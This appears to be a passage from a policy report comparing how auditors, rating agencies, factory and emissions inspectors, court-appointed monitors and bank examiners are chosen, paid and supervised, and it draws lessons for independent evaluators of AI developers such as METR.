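The United States let companies keep hiring their own auditors but began inspecting the auditors' work. Until the early 2000s, American audit firms reviewed one another about once every three years in a system funded by the profession. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects every year the audit firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects most smaller firms every three years.

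PCAOB inspectors review some of each firm's audits and its internal quality controls. If they find that an audit fell short and the firm can't give a satisfactory answer, the PCAOB describes the fault in a public report and the firm must do further work on that audit. The firm has 12 months to correct weaknesses in its quality controls, after which the PCAOB publishes any that remain. The PCAOB can also punish firms. Its reports name the audit firm but not the clients whose audits were inspected.

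Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether investors came to trust company accounts more as a result. They measured how far a company's share price moved over the three days around its annual profit announcement, relative to the gap between those profits and analysts' forecasts. If investors think the figures are reliable, a given surprise should move the price more, whether the news is good or bad.

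Inspections reached auditors at different times, so researchers could compare clients of inspected auditors with clients of auditors not yet inspected. The four largest firms had limited inspections in 2003, and all the large firms had full ones from 2004. For the large firms, Gipper and colleagues used foreign companies listed on American exchanges as a control group, because the board was not yet inspecting their auditors. Inspections of small firms were spread over three years, so clients of firms still waiting could serve as the control group.

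After large auditors came under inspection, their clients' share prices responded almost 20% more strongly to profit surprises, relative to the control group. The effect appeared after the board released its first limited reports and grew after the full inspections. The response also rose significantly among clients of small auditors. In both groups the effect was concentrated in profitable companies. Gipper and colleagues had expected this because investors pay little attention to the size of a loss they think is temporary.

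The main threat to this result is that much else changed at the same time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also imposed new rules on companies' internal controls, and confidence might have recovered from the scandals anyway. But the effect was even stronger at companies exempt from the main rule on internal controls. It was also not concentrated among former clients of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, the companies with the most confidence to regain. The results for small auditors are less exposed to this problem, because their inspections barely overlapped with the start of the other rules.

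Public supervision therefore seems able to make monitors more credible even when the client still chooses them, pays them and can dismiss them. However, the study measures what investors believed, not how many errors auditors found. It also can't separate the effect of inspections from that of new standards or the threat of penalties. The improvement might not carry over fully to AI, because nobody has the power to inspect METR's working papers or punish a careless evaluator, and there is no long record of share prices to show whether readers trust METR's reports.

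Supervision also depends on how strict the supervisor is. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) credits PCAOB inspections with substantial improvements in auditing over two decades. It also asks whether the PCAOB, under new leadership, or the securities regulator that oversees it is now trying to soften the findings for the largest and most politically influential firms, but it doesn't establish that either is doing so. A body that supervised the monitors of AI developers could face similar pressure, since the developers are few and politically important.

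### Who pays for a bond rating?

Rating agencies once sold their opinions to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. When investors paid S&P and bond sellers paid Moody's, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P also began charging sellers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. An improving economy can't easily explain why the gap closed, because both agencies were rating the same bonds.

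The increase was limited to bonds for which S&P had more reason to be generous, either because they promised higher fees or because their lower credit quality presumably made a better rating worth more to the seller. If S&P had simply adopted a more optimistic method in 1974, the increase should have appeared for all bonds.

The switch was a single event at a single agency, and higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong. S&P could have been too harsh before 1974, or sellers might have shared more information once they were paying. The switch also gave S&P customers who had an interest in the result and could take their business elsewhere, which gave each of them much more influence than one investor among thousands of subscribers. The study can't separate the effect of having such customers from the effect of the fee.

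*Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The benefit was greater for companies with stronger reasons to manipulate the information they gave the agency or to pressure it. Investors partly accounted for this by paying less for bonds from companies with long relationships. An honest company with a long relationship would also get less for its bonds, much as an honest retained monitor gets less credit than it deserves.

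Having investors pay creates a different bias. In an experiment described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings leaned towards what suited their investor client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. Outside funding of AI monitors carries a similar risk, because a developer's investors would want favourable reports and its rivals might want unfavourable ones. A common fund would therefore need contributors whose interests don't all align, or rules that keep contributors away from the monitor.

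### Who pays for a factory audit?

Western brands hire private auditors to check whether the factories that supply them use child labour, underpay workers or lock the fire exits. These checks can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Karachi met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

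*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) recounts the case and analyses 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors answered yes or no to a common list of questions, such as whether the aisles were clear and whether workers had received emergency training. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory under different conditions, so lasting differences between good and bad factories should not affect the results.

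Audits recorded an average of 6.5 violations. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors recorded about 0.6 fewer than when the brand paid, a drop of 8%. The difference is much smaller than in Gujarat, probably in part because paying usually gave the factory no control over the auditor. The brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and it could stop hiring an auditor that missed too much. In a few audits the factory may also have chosen the auditor. When Short and colleagues excluded these, the drop was about 6%, though the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. The results fit the idea that who pays matters less when the party under review can't choose or dismiss the monitor.

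Unlike Gujarat's, this comparison had no backcheck, so if auditors recorded fewer violations at a factory that was paying, the factory might really have had fewer at the time. Interviews at the auditing company gave no sign that brands made the better factories pay, but Short and colleagues can't rule this out and call for randomised trials.

Other features of the audit team mattered about as much as who paid:

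- Each additional training course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations, so four courses made up for the effect of the factory paying. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference.
- Teams recorded more violations as their longest-serving member gained experience, but the benefit of each extra year shrank.
- Teams with a member who had audited the same factory before recorded 4% fewer violations.
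- All-female teams recorded about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more.

Surprise visits recorded only 0.2 more violations than visits with several weeks' notice, a difference that could be due to chance.

The result for returning auditors is relevant to embedded evaluators, who see the same people every day. Short and colleagues controlled for factories' tendency to improve between audits. They suggest that returning auditors may focus on problems they already know about and come to share the managers' view. They recommend rotating individual auditors, which a company like METR could do without giving up its access or losing what its other staff have learned. A 4% drop is small, though, and an AI evaluator has far more to learn about a developer than an auditor has about a clothing factory.

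Bias could be stronger in AI audits than these figures suggest, because a reviewer of a risk report can't rely on simple yes-or-no checks. The finding on training should apply more readily to AI audits, since it concerns how well an auditor can recognise a problem.

### Competing to pass cars

New York licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and, at the time of the study, fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages couldn't compete on price, but they could attract customers by being lenient. A driver whose car passes may come back for repairs, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Failing a car makes its owner 11% less likely to return to that garage the next year.

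Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the car's model, age and mileage and the test area. That is roughly one in every 80 failures turned into a pass. The first nearby rival had an effect about three times as large.

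Busy areas might have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases in which leniency would pay less or be harder to arrange:

| Comparison | Why leniency should differ | Effect of nearby rivals on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles | They have no customers to lose | No increase |
| Luxury cars | Their owners are less likely to switch stations | Close to zero |
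| Cars from model year 2001 onwards | A stricter rule makes it harder to hide a fault by erasing its stored code | Close to zero |
| Stations in their first year | They need to win customers | Several times the usual increase |

All four patterns are consistent with garages passing dirty cars to keep customers. Bennett and colleagues do not claim that the effect of competition is definitely causal, because garages choose where to open. They also infer the false passes from overall pass rates, since nobody retested the cars. They estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

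This happened even though the state was supervising the garages. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 inspections, some undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Supervision may well have kept the problem smaller, but it did not remove the incentive created by letting the customer choose the garage.

AI evaluators are probably too scarce to compete this way now, but the White House accord could attract firms with little experience of AI audits. The newcomers in New York responded most to competition, and an audit firm trying to win its first AI developer as a client would be in a similar position.

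### What each study changed

Studies of payment and competition have more consistent findings than studies of selection, but they cover smaller changes. None of those changes transferred all the client's powers over a monitor to a neutral body.

| Study | What varied | Direction of the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Yi, Korean audits | Selection | Better accounts under designated auditors | Designated companies were already riskier |
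| Bae and colleagues, Korean audits | Selection | No consistent improvement, and worse on some measures | Designation came in companies' bad years and was usually brief |
| Kim and Kim, Korean audits | Selection, in turn for each company | Better accounts under designated auditors | Fees and audit hours rose at the same time |
| Gipper and colleagues, American audits | Supervision | Investors responded almost 20% more strongly to profit news | Measures investors' trust, not errors found |
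| Jiang and colleagues, bond ratings | Payment, and with it who the customer was | Higher ratings once sellers paid | One switch at one agency, with no test of accuracy |
| Short and colleagues, factory audits | Payment | 8% fewer violations recorded when the factory or its agent paid | No backchecks, and brands decided who paid |
| Bennett and colleagues, emissions tests | Competition | More cars passed where stations had more rivals | Garages chose their locations |

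## How vigilant are monitors appointed by courts and regulators?

American prosecutors, courts and banking regulators can make a company accept a monitor it doesn't want. Few of these monitors are purely appointed, because the company often proposes the candidates and pays the fees. Bank examiners come closest, because they are public employees with a legal right to see a bank's records. Economists have also measured their strictness better than that of any other monitor in this group.

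### How the Justice Department gets its monitors

Prosecutors often settle a criminal case against a company instead of going to trial. The company pays a fine, promises to reform and sometimes accepts a monitor who checks for a few years whether it does. (A judge can also impose one after a trial, as happened to Apple in 2013 in a case about e-book prices.)

In May 2025, the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division issued new rules for choosing these monitors. Under Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, selection has four steps:

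1. The company nominates three to five candidates and names its favourite.
2. Prosecutors interview them all and can ask for more names if they aren't satisfied.
3. A standing committee, which includes an ethics official, votes on the candidate whom prosecutors recommend.
4. The head of the division reviews the choice, and the deputy attorney general's office has the final say.

The company pays the monitor. The company must promise not to hire the monitor for at least two years after the monitoring ends, and no candidate can have worked for the company in the previous two years. Prosecutors may suggest their own candidates only if the company seems unable or unwilling to propose anyone acceptable and the delay is doing harm.

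These rules should keep out unqualified candidates and those with obvious conflicts, but the company can still leave out a qualified candidate who has a reputation for toughness. The repeat-business problem also remains in a different form. The company can't simply dismiss a monitor who displeases it, but a firm that wants more of this work needs other companies to nominate it. With only six signatories to the White House accord, a firm that upset one AI developer could find that none of the others would nominate it.

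Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) lists cost limits and regular meetings between the monitor, the company and prosecutors among the most notable changes in the department's memo. Every agreement must now cap the monitor's hourly rate. The monitor submits a budget, prosecutors approve an estimate for each phase, and the monitor needs written permission to exceed it. The three parties must meet at least twice a year in what Galeotti calls a "collaborative endeavor".

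Companies had reason to want a limit, since monitors who bill by the hour earn more when they find more to do. But a monitor who finds something unexpected must now persuade prosecutors to have the company pay for following it up, and prosecutors hear the company's objections before deciding.

The memo could also make monitors rarer. Prosecutors must ask whether another regulator already supervises the company well enough, and whether consultants the company hired voluntarily make a monitor unnecessary. Under such a rule, an AI developer could argue that it doesn't need a monitor because it has already given evaluators access. Mondaq reported that the department was also reviewing all existing monitorships to see whether they were still needed.

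Nobody knows what share of violations these monitors detect. Their reports usually stay confidential and nobody independently rechecks them, so the best evidence available is about the terms they work under.

### Boeing's monitor becomes a consultant

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about part of the aircraft's flight control system. In January 2021, prosecutors agreed to defer the case while Boeing reformed, and supervised the company themselves. In May 2024, they concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme.

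Prosecutors then proposed an arrangement much closer to an appointed monitor. Under Boeing's plea agreement of July 2024, the US Department of Justice would advertise for candidates, choose the monitor and oversee the monitor's work. Legal Dive reported that the department would select six finalists and that Boeing could interview them all and reject one.

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2024) gives two reasons. First, prosecutors had promised to choose the monitor "in keeping with the Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion", which the judge took to mean that they would consider race. Second, the deal sidelined the court, because prosecutors would pick the monitor and receive the reports, and the judge could not require Boeing to follow the monitor's anti-fraud advice as a condition of probation.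 Families of the victims had argued that the court should choose the monitor, because prosecutors had already failed for three years to make Boeing comply.

Boeing ended up with a weaker arrangement than the one the judge had rejected. Under the US Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), the company avoided a conviction and hired an "independent compliance consultant" instead.

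| | Monitor planned in July 2024 | Consultant agreed in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes candidates | Prosecutors, after a public advertisement | Boeing |
| Who can refuse one | Boeing, for one of six finalists | Prosecutors, but only on expertise and conflicts of interest |
| Who enforces the advice | Prosecutors, without the court | Nobody, though Boeing must explain any refusal |
| Planned length | Three years' probation | Two years |

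The consultant writes the work plan jointly with Boeing, and the reports stay confidential unless the parties agree otherwise or prosecutors decide to release them. The consultant may not review the substance of Boeing's engineering or manufacturing decisions; that review remains the FAA's job. An AI auditor with a similar mandate could check whether a developer had a procedure for stopping a dangerous release, but not whether its models were dangerous.

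If Boeing's consultant believes that someone at the company may have committed a crime, the consultant must tell prosecutors immediately and let them decide whether to tell Boeing. The published terms for AI evaluators contain no clause as strong as this. OpenAI's assessors must involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches them.

O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, but the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) criticises the agreement because it "does not even pretend to address the need for a truly independent compliance monitor". He pointed out that prosecutors had called a monitor necessary the year before because Boeing couldn't fix its own culture, but were now trusting Boeing to choose who would help fix it. The law let him refuse the dismissal only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith or given no real reasons.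 An appeals court turned down the families' last challenge in May 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

Boeing's case shows the risk of relying on prosecutors as the neutral body. Within a year, they changed their minds about whether the company needed a monitor, and the judge who disagreed had no power to overrule them.

### When the regulator only approves the choice

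Regulators often order a company to hire an outside expert, keeping only the right to approve the company's choice. The largest case followed the American housing crash, when mortgage companies' staff had signed foreclosure papers without checking them. In April 2011, federal banking regulators ordered 14 of these companies to hire independent consultants to look for borrowers wrongly harmed in 2009 and 2010. The companies chose and paid the consultants, and the regulators approved them.

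By early 2013, the consultants had cost about $2 billion, and the Independent Foreclosure Review had yet to compensate any borrower. The regulators stopped most of the reviews. Thirteen companies instead paid about $3.6 billion in cash to roughly 4.2 million borrowers, an average of less than $900 each, mostly without anyone determining whether each borrower had been harmed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, blamed the complexity of the reviews, vague guidance and the regulators' failure to check that the consultants were applying the same tests.

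It's hard to tell how much the consultants favoured the companies, because so few reviews reached a result. But the White House accord could easily repeat the problem of inconsistent tests, because a clean report could mean something different under each of the six sets of internal standards.

New York's banking regulator, the Department of Financial Services, has better evidence of consultants softening their findings. In 2004, regulators required the bank Standard Chartered to have a consultant they found acceptable review past payments for signs of money laundering, and the bank hired Deloitte. The department later found that Deloitte had removed a recommendation from its final report, mainly because the bank objected. The deleted passage explained how banks could manipulate payment messages to evade money laundering controls. Deloitte had also given Standard Chartered confidential information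 about other banks. In 2013, Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and to do no consulting for a year at banks the department supervised.

A few years later, the same bank, Standard Chartered, hired Promontory, a consulting firm that employed many former regulators, to identify payments that might have broken American sanctions. The bank hired Promontory through its lawyers, and the authorities relied on the results. The department concluded that Promontory had softened its reports to please the bank. In 2015, Promontory paid $15 million, accepted a six-month ban on some new work and conceded that it had sometimes failed to meet the department's current requirements for consultants.

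The department uncovered both cases by reading the consultants' drafts and emails. The finished reports would not have revealed the problem in either case. This kind of check takes few resources and is possible even when nobody can repeat the monitor's work. A body supervising AI evaluators could require them to keep every draft, together with the developer's comments, and could compare a sample with the published reports. These two cases can't show how common the problem is, because regulators investigate where they already suspect something.

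In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to obtain an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC with the FTC's approval. PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During those two years, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The data covered up to 87 million people.

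In 2019, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and rewrote the terms for the company's assessor. The FTC can now remove the assessor as well as approve its selection. The assessor must collect and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers say, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. In 2023, the FTC announced that the assessor under the new terms had found gaps and weaknesses serious enough to put the public at substantial risk.

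The change from a clean report to a critical one is encouraging, but the FTC changed the evidence rules and the power of removal at the same time, after a record fine that had already made everyone more careful. The evidence rules may have mattered most, because an assessor who accepts managers' statements will miss what the managers leave out, whoever appointed the assessor.

### What a bank examiner can do

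Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work all year, often from offices in the bank's building. Examiners visit smaller banks every 12 or 18 months. At both, they read internal documents, review loans and question managers. They then rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble) on six things, including its capital, management and ability to pay out cash, and give it an overall rating on the same scale.

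A bank can't decline an examination, and obstructing one is a federal crime. A poor rating raises what the bank pays for deposit insurance and can block a merger. If examiners find a fault, regulators can ask the bank to sign an agreement to fix it. If that fails, they can issue binding orders, remove senior managers or withdraw deposit insurance, without which few banks could survive.

METR lacks a bank examiner's powers at Anthropic, but it can publish its conclusions. Examiners' ratings of banks are secret, and the public has to infer an examiner's opinion from what the regulator does next, so even a very vigilant examiner does little to inform customers directly. A public body that monitored AI developers the way examiners monitor banks might learn more than METR does but disclose less.

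### Two examiners at the same bank

Banks can choose a state or a national charter, and the choice affects who supervises them. That makes it hard to tell a strict regulator from one that happens to supervise weak banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a rule that followed a 1994 law. Under the rule, state-chartered banks in good condition alternated between federal and state examinations on a fixed timetable. The federal examiner came from either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Federal and state examiners rated the same bank on the same scale, and the bank's health did not affect whose turn it was.

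Federal examiners were much stricter than state examiners. Between 1996 and 2010 they made 62% of all downgrades, and 69% of the serious ones that left a bank with a rating of 3 or worse. Where the Federal Reserve was the federal examiner, it made 73% of the downgrades. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by making 55% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Most questions in an AI risk report would leave at least as much room for judgement.

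Under federal examiners, banks held more capital, admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits, but they didn't lend less. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the examiners arrived. A developer with six months' warning of a stricter monitor could prepare in the same way, as the plants in Gujarat could.

The stricter ratings seem to have been more accurate, though strictness doesn't guarantee accuracy. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. Within the sample, a bank whose past federal ratings had been unusually harsh relative to its state ratings was about 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" later. This second result is weaker evidence of accuracy because regulators define a problem bank as one they have rated 4 or 5, so it only shows that examiners' opinions predict other examiners' opinions. The result on failures avoids this problem,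 but states differ in many ways besides their examiners.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used the same timetable to measure the effects of strict supervision in a crisis. Some banks happened to have a federal examiner early in the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators were too stretched to start on other banks, so they kept concentrating on those they had already marked as troubled. Banks under this stricter supervision admitted more losses and paid out less to shareholders. Their chance of failing rose by 3.2 percentage points, compared with a failure rate of only 3.4% across the whole sample.

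Regulators usually decide when to close a failing bank, so stricter supervision didn't necessarily make those banks weaker. Regulators closed the strictly supervised banks about a year sooner, and each failure cost the insurance fund less. But these banks also lent less during the crisis, including in types of loan that rarely went bad. An appointed monitor with real powers can do harm by being too strict as well as too lenient, and a developer that had to stop a safe training run would be harmed in a similar way.

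### Why state examiners were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues then compared states and banks to find out what widened the gap between federal and state ratings. The table shows the effect of a difference of one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average.

| Difference between states or banks | Change in the federal-state gap |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% wider |
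| Larger bank | About 30% wider |
| Fewer examiners who later found jobs in finance | About 25% wider |
| Slower growth in house prices | About 20% wider |
| Smaller share of the budget spent on training | About 10% wider |
| Fewer examiners per bank, or a smaller budget per dollar supervised | No clear change |

The local economy had the largest effect. When jobs were scarce, state examiners were more reluctant to downgrade a local bank, presumably because doing so could lead to closures and less lending. The regulator already wanted the bank to survive, so the bank didn't have to bribe or hire anyone to get this leniency.

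A national government that wants its own AI developers to win has a similar conflict of interest. The evidence suggests that its monitors would be most lenient when the industry was struggling, perhaps after a fall in share prices. A developer short of money might be tempted to cut corners on safety at the same time.

The result for large banks has several possible explanations. Payment may have had some influence, because state regulators depend on fees that rise with a bank's size, whereas the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for these examinations. But large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily switch regulators.

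Agarwal and colleagues found that bank ratings were stricter in states whose examiners more often moved into finance, and in states with more experienced examiners. This contradicts the common "revolving door" explanation for lenient regulation, that examiners go easy on companies that might hire them later. The researchers' explanation is that banks hire skilled examiners, who find more problems. The study measured later careers from online CVs and compared whole states, so it could easily have missed individual examiners who softened a rating with a job in mind. It also measured only the gap between state and federal examiners, so it would not have detected any leniency they shared.

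Banks could also influence their supervision by changing supervisors. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched regulators in 2007 after its existing ones grew critical of its property valuations and riskier loans. It moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also oversaw Washington Mutual, a $300 billion lender. Washington Mutual collapsed the next year, in the largest bank failure in American history, and a congressional investigation put much of the blame on disagreements between its regulators that delayed action. Countrywide was able to leave its regulators even though they were public bodies that no bank could dismiss. If AI developers could choose between several neutral bodies, perhaps by moving to another state or country, they could shop for a regulator much as companies shop for an auditor.

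### Deference at the New York Fed

Resident examiners at big banks see the same people every day, so they have a different problem from examiners who visit small banks. In 2009, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks, asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to study what the New York Fed should learn from the financial crisis. Beim (2014) later described the request to the Senate.

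Beim's report was harsh on the people who had ordered it. Some interviewees believed that supervisors had deferred too much to banks, and so had been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up (Common Dreams, 2014). Examiners feared making a mistake or contradicting their superiors. Managers sought consensus and weakened findings by putting them through too many layers of review. One supervisor told Beim that he had seen regulatory capture set in "within three weeks on the job" (CU Times, 2014).

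If capture can begin that quickly, rotating examiners every few years will not prevent it. Beim's interviewees also offered another explanation, that the staff who dealt with the banks lacked seniority, training, experience and confidence. This fits the finding that trained and experienced state examiners gave stricter ratings. An inexperienced examiner may defer to a bank's senior managers simply because the managers understand the business better.

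The report is based on interviews and has no comparison group, so it can't show how many problems examiners missed. It does show that people inside a public regulator recognised capture among their own colleagues, even though the regulator had strong powers and no fees from the banks to lose.

Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner stationed at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, later alleged that the Fed had dismissed her for acting as Beim had recommended. She had secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues, and journalists who heard the recordings argued that these supported Beim's account. The New York Fed rejected the allegations. A US Senate hearing in 2014 took up her case and complaints from other former employees. Outsiders could debate the culture of bank supervision only because a lawsuit and the secret recordings had made it public.

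### Slowness at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank seven weeks later. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had acted too slowly on the faults they found.

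Examiners knew about the bank's weaknesses. When it failed, they had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. In August 2022, they lowered its management rating and began to prepare a formal understanding with the bank about what it had to fix, but they still hadn't issued it seven months later.

Part of the explanation was that the bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, which moved it into a stricter category of supervision under a new team. The Federal Reserve had also been losing supervisors while the banking industry grew. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure in those years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before drawing a conclusion. These admissions are damaging, even though the Federal Reserve was judging itself and outsiders may suspect it of leniency.

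AI developers can change even faster than Silicon Valley Bank did. If a monitor takes seven months to turn a finding into a demand, the developer may have released one or two new models by then.

The failure was unusual. Correia and colleagues studied confidential ratings from 2000 to 2023 and found that supervisors usually see a bank's failure coming in the year before it happens. Examinations of failing banks become more than twice as frequent. Over 80% of banks that failed had already faced a public enforcement action from a federal regulator, compared with 35% of those that survived. But most of these banks failed slowly as their loans went bad, which gave examiners time to react. A bank run takes days, and the AI accidents that safety commitments are meant to prevent could be just as sudden.

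### Powers, staffing, rotation or appointment?

Public bodies appointed both the federal and the state examiners, so public appointment can't explain the difference between them. Those bodies differed in how much they cared about the local economy and how well they trained their examiners. Taking the choice of monitor away from an AI developer is therefore not enough. The body that chooses must also have little to lose if the developer fails or becomes angry. A court looks better than a ministry of industry by that test, though Boeing's case shows how easily a court can end up with no say.

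There is stronger evidence that legal powers help monitors get at the truth. Correia and colleagues found that banks were much more likely to correct their published accounts just after an examination. In failing banks, these corrections could account for up to half of the fall in capital over their last five years. Examiners could open the loan files and insist on a new figure, while PwC, Deloitte and Promontory could only ask. But legal powers alone don't make a monitor vigilant, since the examiners at the New York Fed and Silicon Valley Bank had the same powers and used them too timidly.

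Examiners' skill seems to matter more than their numbers. Training and experience made a clear difference to how strict state examiners were, but the number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget did not. A neutral body with money for monitors of AI developers might therefore do better to pay a few experienced people well than to hire many beginners. The careers of state examiners also suggest that it shouldn't be too alarmed if some of its best people eventually leave for industry.

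Rotation between two regulators is useful mainly because the second can expose the leniency of the first, but it is no substitute for having both present. State-chartered banks had faced federal and state supervision at the same time before the two regulators began alternating examinations. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones whose supervision hadn't changed, and found that the state-chartered banks' ratings became more generous after the change, when the more lenient regulator conducted every second examination alone. For AI developers, having two teams examine the same model at the same time would cost more than having them alternate years, but the developer would never have a year with only the more lenient team.

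## Does a confrontational monitor learn more than a cooperative one?

A public body appointed the New York Fed's examiners, who could demand almost any record from a bank, yet their style was cooperative and some deferred to the bank's managers. Conversely, monitors hired by the company they test can be confrontational. Many companies hire hackers to break into their own networks, and these hackers lie, disguise themselves and attack without warning because the client wants them to.

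An AI evaluator can also be confrontational with the model while cooperating with the developer's staff. Accenture's evaluators will attack Claude to find its weaknesses, but they will need Anthropic's engineers to explain some of what they see. Even aggressive attacks on the model won't lose them anyone's goodwill, so the choice between confrontation and cooperation matters mainly for how they deal with people and records.

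### How each style works

A confrontational monitor relies on methods that make it harder to hide problems. Surprise visits leave the company no time to prepare. Compulsion, the legal power to demand a document or an answer, removes the option of staying silent. Public criticism pressures the company not to refuse.

A confrontational monitor loses information that people would otherwise volunteer. Staff who expect criticism answer only the question the monitor asked, bring a lawyer and put less in writing. This hurts most when the monitor doesn't know what to ask, which is common in AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies rarely make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Without such claims to check, a monitor needs people to explain things.

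A cooperative monitor can get those explanations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the company's aim of closing the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic answered questions in writing, let METR interview key employees, and handed over an unredacted draft of its Alignment Stress-Testing Team's review of the report. A monitor with legal powers could have demanded that draft, but only after learning that it existed.

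Cooperative monitors may become lenient, and they also spend a lot of time asking permission. The post *total research transparency would be nice*, written by someone who had just led a long AI risk project involving several organisations, complains that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish.

Whether a confrontational monitor detects more violations than a cooperative one depends on what share of the company's violations are deliberate. Suppose a cooperative monitor detects 80% of honest mistakes but only 20% of violations that managers are hiding, while a confrontational one detects 50% of each. If managers are hiding one violation in ten, the cooperative monitor detects 74% of the total and the confrontational one 50%. They detect the same number if managers are hiding half of the violations, and the confrontational monitor detects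 more if managers are hiding more than half. But the monitor has to choose a style before it knows how much the company is hiding.

### Starting gently and escalating

The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way around this problem in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator would start by cooperating with every company and become harsher only with those that don't respond.

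Earlier research treated regulation as a repeated game. In each round, the company chooses whether to comply or evade, and the regulator chooses whether to help or punish. If they play only once, the company does best by evading and the regulator by punishing, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If they expect to meet many times, the regulator can do better by helping at first, punishing evasion in the next round, and forgiving the company once it complies again. A company that understands this has a reason to comply from the start.

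Ayres and Braithwaite pictured the regulator's options as a pyramid. Officials do most of their work at the bottom, by persuading and advising companies. The levels above are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, its withdrawal. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that having a severe penalty available makes persuasion more effective, because both sides know what a refusal could lead to.

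The approach has two weaknesses that matter for AI. A regulator can't punish evasion that it doesn't notice, so escalation works only if the regulator is vigilant. A retained monitor also has very few ways to escalate. METR can raise a concern privately, publish its disagreement, complain about redactions or leave. It can't fine Anthropic or stop a release, and leaving, its last step, would end its access.

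Ayres and Braithwaite worried about capture too, since a regulator that spends most of its time persuading a company gets to know it well. They proposed adding a third party, such as a consumer group or trade union, with the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the same right to sue. An evaluator like METR could fill that role alongside a public AI regulator. The regulator would impose penalties, and METR could tell the public if it thought the regulator had become too lenient.

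### Inspectors' styles in Australian nursing homes

Toni Makkai and Braithwaite compared inspectors' styles in *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994). In the late 1980s, the Australian government began sending small teams to rate nursing homes on 31 broad standards, in areas such as privacy, food and medical care. Researchers on the wider project interviewed the managers of more than 400 homes. For this study, Makkai and Braithwaite surveyed inspectors about how they should treat a home that broke the rules, then compared each home's ratings with those from its next inspection, about two years later.

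They distinguished three attitudes among inspectors. Tolerant inspectors avoided expressing disapproval. Stigmatising inspectors disapproved and treated the managers as bad people. The third group clearly disapproved of the violation but treated the managers with respect and let them put it behind them. Braithwaite calls this third approach reintegrative shaming.

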